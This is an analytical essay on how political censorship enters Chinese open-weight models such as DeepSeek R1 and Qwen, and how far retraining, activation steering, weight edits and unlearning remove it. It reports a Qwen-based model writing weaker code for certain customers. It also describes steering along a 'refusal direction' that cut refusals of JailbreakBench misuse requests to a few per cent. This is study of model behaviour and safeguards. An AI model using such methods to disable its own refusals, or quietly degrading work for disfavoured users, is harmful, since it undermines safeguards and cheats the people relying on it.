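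R1-1776's undisclosed training data is a more serious problem than its name, which is not evidence about the model's answers. In the thread *Perplexity should open source the dataset used for fine-tuning*, started by deh40, a user asked the company to publish the data so that the public could judge whether it was unbiased. A participant argued that undisclosed fine-tuning is worse than a content filter, because a customer can see and switch off a filter on a service such as Microsoft's Azure. This concern applies equally to DeepSeek's undisclosed political training.

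A retrained or adapted model can acquire new restrictions. China Media Project's *DeepSeek’s Democratic Deficit* (2025) describes a version of R1 that Ola, an Indian technology company, appeared to have adapted for India. This version answered questions about China that R1 refused, but declined to criticize Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government, much as R1 declined to criticize China's. It is unclear whether Ola changed the weights or added a filter or instructions.

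One reply to the critics is that a somewhat slanted answer is still better than no answer, because readers can check it. R1-1776's answer about population control criticizes Beijing, citing China's one-child policy as an example of "historical misuse by authoritarian regimes". But it also gives six advantages of population control, whereas R1 only praised the Chinese government. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* defends the retraining as an effort to reflect the user's values, which nearly concedes that Perplexity changed the model's values as well as its willingness to answer.

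Researchers could measure a new slant by pairing questions about China with similar ones about other countries, as CTGT did in its distillation study. If R1-1776 treated China more harshly than comparable countries, and by a wider margin than other American models did, the critics would have a good case. The preference for R1's answers over R1-1776's in Naseh and colleagues' test does not establish such a slant, because it could have come from factual errors or differences in style.

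The China Media Project objects, conversely, that decensoring leaves too much of the official narrative in place. It distinguishes withholding information from "public opinion guidance" (舆论导向), the Party's term for steering what people think. On permitted subjects such as natural disasters in China, R1's answers present government figures as infallible and the official response as effective and humane. These subjects might not appear on a list of 300 censored topics, so retraining based on such a list could leave R1's answers about them unchanged.

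China Media Project's evidence does not support its June 2025 conclusion that Western companies had found official narratives "nearly impossible to remove entirely". It relied on its March test of R1-1776, done before Perplexity corrected its service, and on Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a separate model that the Californian company Bespoke Labs had trained on R1's output. Bespoke-Stratos-32B repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan in both English and Chinese, but it may have learned that position from R1's answers or from its own starting model.

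### What a successful retrain proves

If retraining removes a political control that the original model shows on the same hardware and software, that is strong evidence that the control was in the weights, because nothing else has changed. Tests of unmodified R1 on other companies' services support this conclusion. China Media Project found that even without DeepSeek's deployment filter, a copy hosted by the American chip company Nvidia called Taiwan's "reunification" with China an unstoppable trend.

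Retraining alone does not show whether R1 already contained the facts. The answers R1 gave when made to reason, and Microsoft's use of R1 to write training answers, are better evidence that it did.

Nor does a retrain show when the control entered. The parameters of R1-1776 are the sum of those of the base model and every later change:

θ_R1-1776 = θ_base + Δ_SFT + Δ_RL + Δ_retrain

Perplexity's retraining came after DeepSeek's and can override a control introduced at any earlier stage, so its success doesn't show where the control came from. Perplexity's examples would look the same whether DeepSeek had introduced the control in pre-training, SFT or RL, and SFT can suppress a behaviour that RL introduced. If controls from some stages are harder to remove, the number of examples needed might help identify the stage, but nobody has measured how that number varies by stage. Researchers could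 do so by introducing the same control into copies of a small model at different stages and comparing how many examples it takes to remove each one.

Perplexity's scores for the models before retraining are better evidence of the stage at which the controls entered. R1 censored about 85 per cent of answers, and DeepSeek's 70B student censored 80.53 per cent, although DeepSeek trained it only by SFT. If the scores are comparable, SFT was enough to produce nearly all of R1's control, and the final RL stage may have added little. The student's control is unlikely to come from Meta's earlier training, because the three other American models in the table scored 5 per cent or less.

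Perplexity's result conflicts with the 0.15 per cent that Naseh and colleagues measured for the same student model, which suggested that the controls came from RL. Perplexity tested in several languages and defined censorship more broadly, which may explain part of the gap. It also had a commercial interest in a high censorship score for the model it was improving.

China Media Project reports that R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without SFT or a harmlessness reward, appears to have minimal restrictions on politically sensitive answers. This also suggests that the controls enter in post-training rather than pre-training, but the observation is informal and comes without prompts or counts.

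## Controls removed by editing the weights

Perplexity and Microsoft changed R1 by training it on tens or hundreds of thousands of new answers. A weight edit instead changes a model's parameters or internal activity directly, without ordinary retraining. The model gets no new answers to learn from, so any facts it recalls afterward were already in its weights. If a small edit removes a political control and leaves everything else working, that may also suggest that the developer added the control late in training.

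### Directions in a model's activity

Researchers treat the several thousand numbers that make up a model's internal activity as a position in a space with that many dimensions, much as two numbers give a position on a map. A direction in this space is like north on the map. If the questions a model refuses lie far along one direction, and the questions it answers lie far the opposite way, that direction corresponds to refusal. A question's score on the direction is

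s = (h − h₀) · v

where h is the model's activity at the end of the question, h₀ is a reference point between refusing and answering, and v is the direction, with length one.

A score that predicts refusals does not necessarily cause them. It might only track the subject of the question, as Frank's probes may have done. Researchers test for a cause by steering, which means changing the score while the model is writing and leaving its activity in every other direction alone. If lowering the score makes the model answer questions it used to refuse, and raising it makes the model refuse harmless ones, the direction helps to cause refusals. The second result matters because a large disturbance can stop a model refusing just by disrupting it, but would not produce well-formed refusals of harmless requests.

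Steering lasts only while someone applies it. A company that wants to distribute the result has to build the change into the parameters.

### *Steering the CensorShip*

Cyberey and Evans first looked for a refusal direction in eight chat models from American and Chinese developers, using harmful and harmless requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 kinds of misuse, lowering the score reduced the average probability of refusal from 91 to 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 92 to 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. On a sample of ordinary requests, raising it made Qwen2.5-7B go from refusing 1 per cent to refusing nearly all, and made Llama 2 7B refuse about half. These results show that refusal in general has a direction that researchers can control in both American and Chinese models, but they do not concern politics.

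In the second experiment, Cyberey and Evans tested three of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using 1,455 prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China and 513 harmful requests. The table gives percentages of each set.

| Student | Harmful requests refused | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts answered without reasoning or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.6 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
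| Qwen 7B | 23.0 | 32.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.7 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's table, though the paper's text gives the share as above 44 per cent. Many of these answers were official narratives. In one of the two prompt sets, the student models usually refused questions about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests, but answered questions about Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang without reasoning. Even a harmful request about brainwashing produced a statement about core socialist values.

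An older Qwen model had refused some of the questions in the other prompt set, so the rates may be higher than for ordinary political questions. The conversation format probably matters more. It ended right after the marker that opens the reasoning, without the line break that DeepSeek recommends, so the students could close the reasoning immediately. If Naseh and colleagues' software added the line break, that would help explain why they found almost no censorship in the same students.

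Cyberey and Evans then found a direction for skipped reasoning in the 7B student. Lowering the score on this direction made the student more likely to start reasoning, and raising it had the opposite effect. They give examples of how this changed political answers, but no overall rate. In one example, the student had refused to explain why the Tiananmen killings are taboo, but after steering it listed reasons, including government censorship.

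The student model's answer on Taiwan's independence depended on the strength of the steering. It began with Beijing's position, called the matter complex at a moderate setting, and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation at the strongest. None of the three answers is more clearly the model's "real" view than the others. The Tiananmen example is more useful, because steering cannot supply facts the model doesn't already have.

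The experiment also shows that SFT was enough to create the direction for skipped reasoning. The students had no RL, and the models they started from did not write separate reasoning traces that they could skip.

### DeepSeek R1 Slim

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses AI models, announced a smaller version of R1 in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* on 19 November 2025. The company removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters using tensor networks, a mathematical technique from quantum physics that represents large tables of numbers with smaller ones. It says it also found and removed the weights "storing political topic restrictions".

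Multiverse then put R1 Slim through an "extensive healing process" to restore its accuracy. Healing a compressed model normally means training it further, and Multiverse does not describe the training data. If that data included frank answers about China, the training could have removed some of the political controls, so R1 Slim is poor evidence of what editing the weights can do alone.

Multiverse describes compression and censorship removal as two separate operations, whereas Futurism's *AI Uncensored* describes the censorship as among the "least important parameters" that compression discards. Compression alone can restore refusals, as it did in an 8-bit copy of the 70B version of R1-1776.

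Multiverse reports minimal losses on six general benchmarks and says "extensive tests" showed that political censorship no longer affected the model's answers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Quantum physicists have shrunk and “de-censored” DeepSeek R1* (2025), the political test had only about 25 questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen and the memes comparing Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh. GPT-5 judged the answers, as fleahunter also notes in *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*. Even if every answer passed, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 per cent on similar questions.

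Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, warned in the same article that claims of complete removal may be overstated. Cao argues that Chinese censorship enters at every stage of training, from data collection to final alignment, so testing a model on so few questions cannot show that it is free of censorship. This objection applies most strongly to official narratives on subjects that the tests did not cover.

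Multiverse Computing has since released cleaner examples. *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) describes an edit that used no new parameters or training data, and claims identical behaviour on prompts that the original model did not censor. The company published the weights, test questions and evaluation code, so outsiders can check this claim much more easily than the one about R1 Slim. In July 2026, it added versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, for which it relied on an internal benchmark.

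### The releases of October 2026

Interpretic AI and Hirundo published much larger before-and-after tests in October 2026. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that a judge marked as censored. Hirundo's figures also count answers marked as political bias or propaganda.

| Company and model | Questions | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic, Qwen3.8-27B | 113, in Chinese | 86.7 | 3.5 |
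| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 of its own | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B | 500 of its own | 89.8 | 2.8 |

Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu's study, so its choice of questions was more independent than Hirundo's. The true rate for the modified model on similar questions is probably between 1 and 9 per cent. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how small the edit was or whether it involved any training.

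Hirundo used what it calls behavioral unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. Luria describes the control as removed "directly from its weights", but any retraining changes the weights. Editing requires someone to work out which part of the model to change, usually by measuring its internal activity. Extra training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the model's answers meet a target, and nobody has to know where the control is. The training examples can also introduce new facts or a new slant. Hirundo's results are therefore closer to those for R1-1776 than to those of a successful edit.

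The modified Qwen3-Coder also wrote code differently. The original model had written weaker code for a US defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. After the unlearning, the three main gaps in code quality that Hirundo measured were no longer statistically significant, although one gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer remained significant in a further comparison. If the same part of the model produced both the political answers and the weaker code, the control was less separate from the model's other behaviour than Hirundo's account suggests. The extra training may instead have changed the two independently.

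All three companies report figures that promote modified models they sell or publish, and the October results have no known independent replication. The nearest thing to an outside check is a hobbyist's attempt to retrain the model that Interpretic edited. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* reports that training a small add-on for Qwen3.8-27B raised the model's score on 18 questions about China from 10 to 12. An add-on borrowed from the previous generation did equally well. The model failed questions about the Tiananmen crackdown and the Tank Man in all three attempts, both before and after the training. This does not contradict Interpretic, because the method was different, but it suggests that not every small change removes the control in Qwen3.8.

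Repeated runs would make all these figures more reliable. *BigBubba Qwen3.6 27B* reports that the same prompt can produce a whitewash, a refusal or the truth on different runs, even when the software is set to always choose the most probable token, so its author asked each question five times.

### What a small change implies

Multiverse and Hirundo both report that removing political controls did little harm to their models' other abilities, as expected if the controls have little in common with those abilities. Both also say that their models still refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the edits did not just weaken refusal in general. That would also have made the models more willing to help build a bomb. The results are consistent with controls that came from a limited number of political examples or reward labels late in training. A view of China absorbed from millions of pre-training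 documents would probably be harder to separate from what the model knows about Chinese history.

Removing controls by editing the weights is compatible with Lin's argument that post-training does not add a removable filter to a neutral core. A single parameter can contribute to many directions, so two behaviours can share parameters and still respond to separate changes. Lin's advice to test retrained models for lost abilities and shifted values also applies to edited models. The benchmarks Multiverse used for R1 Slim cover schoolwork, common sense and arithmetic, so they could easily miss damage to the model's knowledge of Chinese politics.

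The case for a separable control is much stronger for refusals than for official narratives. If an edit stopped the distilled 32B model from refusing any of Cyberey and Evans's sensitive prompts and changed nothing else, the measured refusal rate would fall from 44 per cent to zero, but the third of answers that the model gave without reasoning would stay the same. Interpretic itself cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

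Different controls may also need different edits. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* found that Qwen3.5-9B refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen, gives propaganda on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Falun Gong, and deflects questions about Xi and the Party's rule. An edit aimed at refusals might change only the Tiananmen responses.

Official wording seems harder to remove. In *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, a hobbyist retrained Qwen3.6-27B on 492 pairs of answers. The official framing weakened gradually with each pass through the data, whereas every other score reached its maximum after one. The test had only 29 questions and checked the answers for set words, so it is a weak guide to other models. But one would expect this pattern if some of the framing came from pre-training. Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to the Chinese government with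 extra pre-training on state media. That training involved no refusals that an edit could later remove.

Measurements on a continuous scale also make removal look less complete. In November 2026, Hirundo modified 17 "decision models", small models built on Qwen that judge whether another AI system should answer a request. Before the update, these models rated requests about China as more deserving of restriction than similar requests about other places. For one of Perplexity's models, the gap was 16 points out of 100. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports that the update reduced this bias by 46 to 82 per cent. That reduction would leave Perplexity's model with a gap of 3 to 9 points, which a count of blocked requests might not detect.

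How easily a control can be removed does not show when it entered training. Models can have simple directions for things they learned in pre-training. Cyberey and Evans adapted their method from earlier work on gender bias, which models learn at least partly from ordinary text. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that refusals in two base models depended on the same pattern of activity as in their chat versions. A developer could also make a late control hard to remove by training it with many examples in many languages.

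The version of a model that developers start from can be better evidence of where controls enter training than how easily they modify it. In June 2024, Willison (2024) asked whether further training could remove Qwen2's censorship, and cited developer Leonard Lin's finding that some Dolphin models built on Qwen2 showed little or none of it. If those models started from Qwen2's chat version, the further training removed a control. If they started from the base model, there may have been no control to remove, which would suggest that Alibaba added it in post-training.

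Researchers could test this within a single model family by finding the direction for political refusals in a finished Qwen model, then steering the matching base model along it while it completes a transcript about Tiananmen. If the base model began to refuse questions about Tiananmen but not about the Gwangju killings, a political control would have been available before post-training. If steering had no such effect, post-training probably created the direction or connected it to Chinese politics.
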